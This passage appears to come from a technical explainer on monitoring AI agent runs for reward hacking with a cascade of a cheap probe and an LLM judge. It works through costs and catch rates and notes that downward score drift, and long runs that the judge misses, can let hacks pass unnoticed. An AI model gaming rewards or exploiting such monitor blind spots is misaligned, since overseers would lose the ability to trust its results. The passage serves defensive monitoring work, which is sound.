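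A cascade copes better when the probe's scores drift upwards on a new task than when they drift downwards. Suppose the probe sends 10% of good runs and 95% of hacks to a judge, which costs one cent per run and flags 5% of the good runs and 90% of the hacks it reads. In the example with 100,000 runs, the judge reads about 10,100 runs for $101, and the cascade catches about 85 hacks with 500 false alarms. If the scores drift upwards and the probe sends on 30% of good runs, the cost triples and false alarms rise to about 1,500, which the developer will notice. If the scores drift downwards and the probe sends on only half the hacks, the cascade catches about 45, but the bill also falls, so the developer may not notice.

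The judge costs more than the probe, but it can also fail to transfer. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, so the judge needs the same checks on the new task as the probe. It is also sensible to escalate any run much longer than those in the probe's training data, whatever its score, because the probe may be confidently wrong about it. Sending the judge a random 1% of the runs that the probe clears would cost about $9 in the example. If the probe misses only a few hacks, a sample this small will rarely include one, but it should show when the probe has started to miss many.
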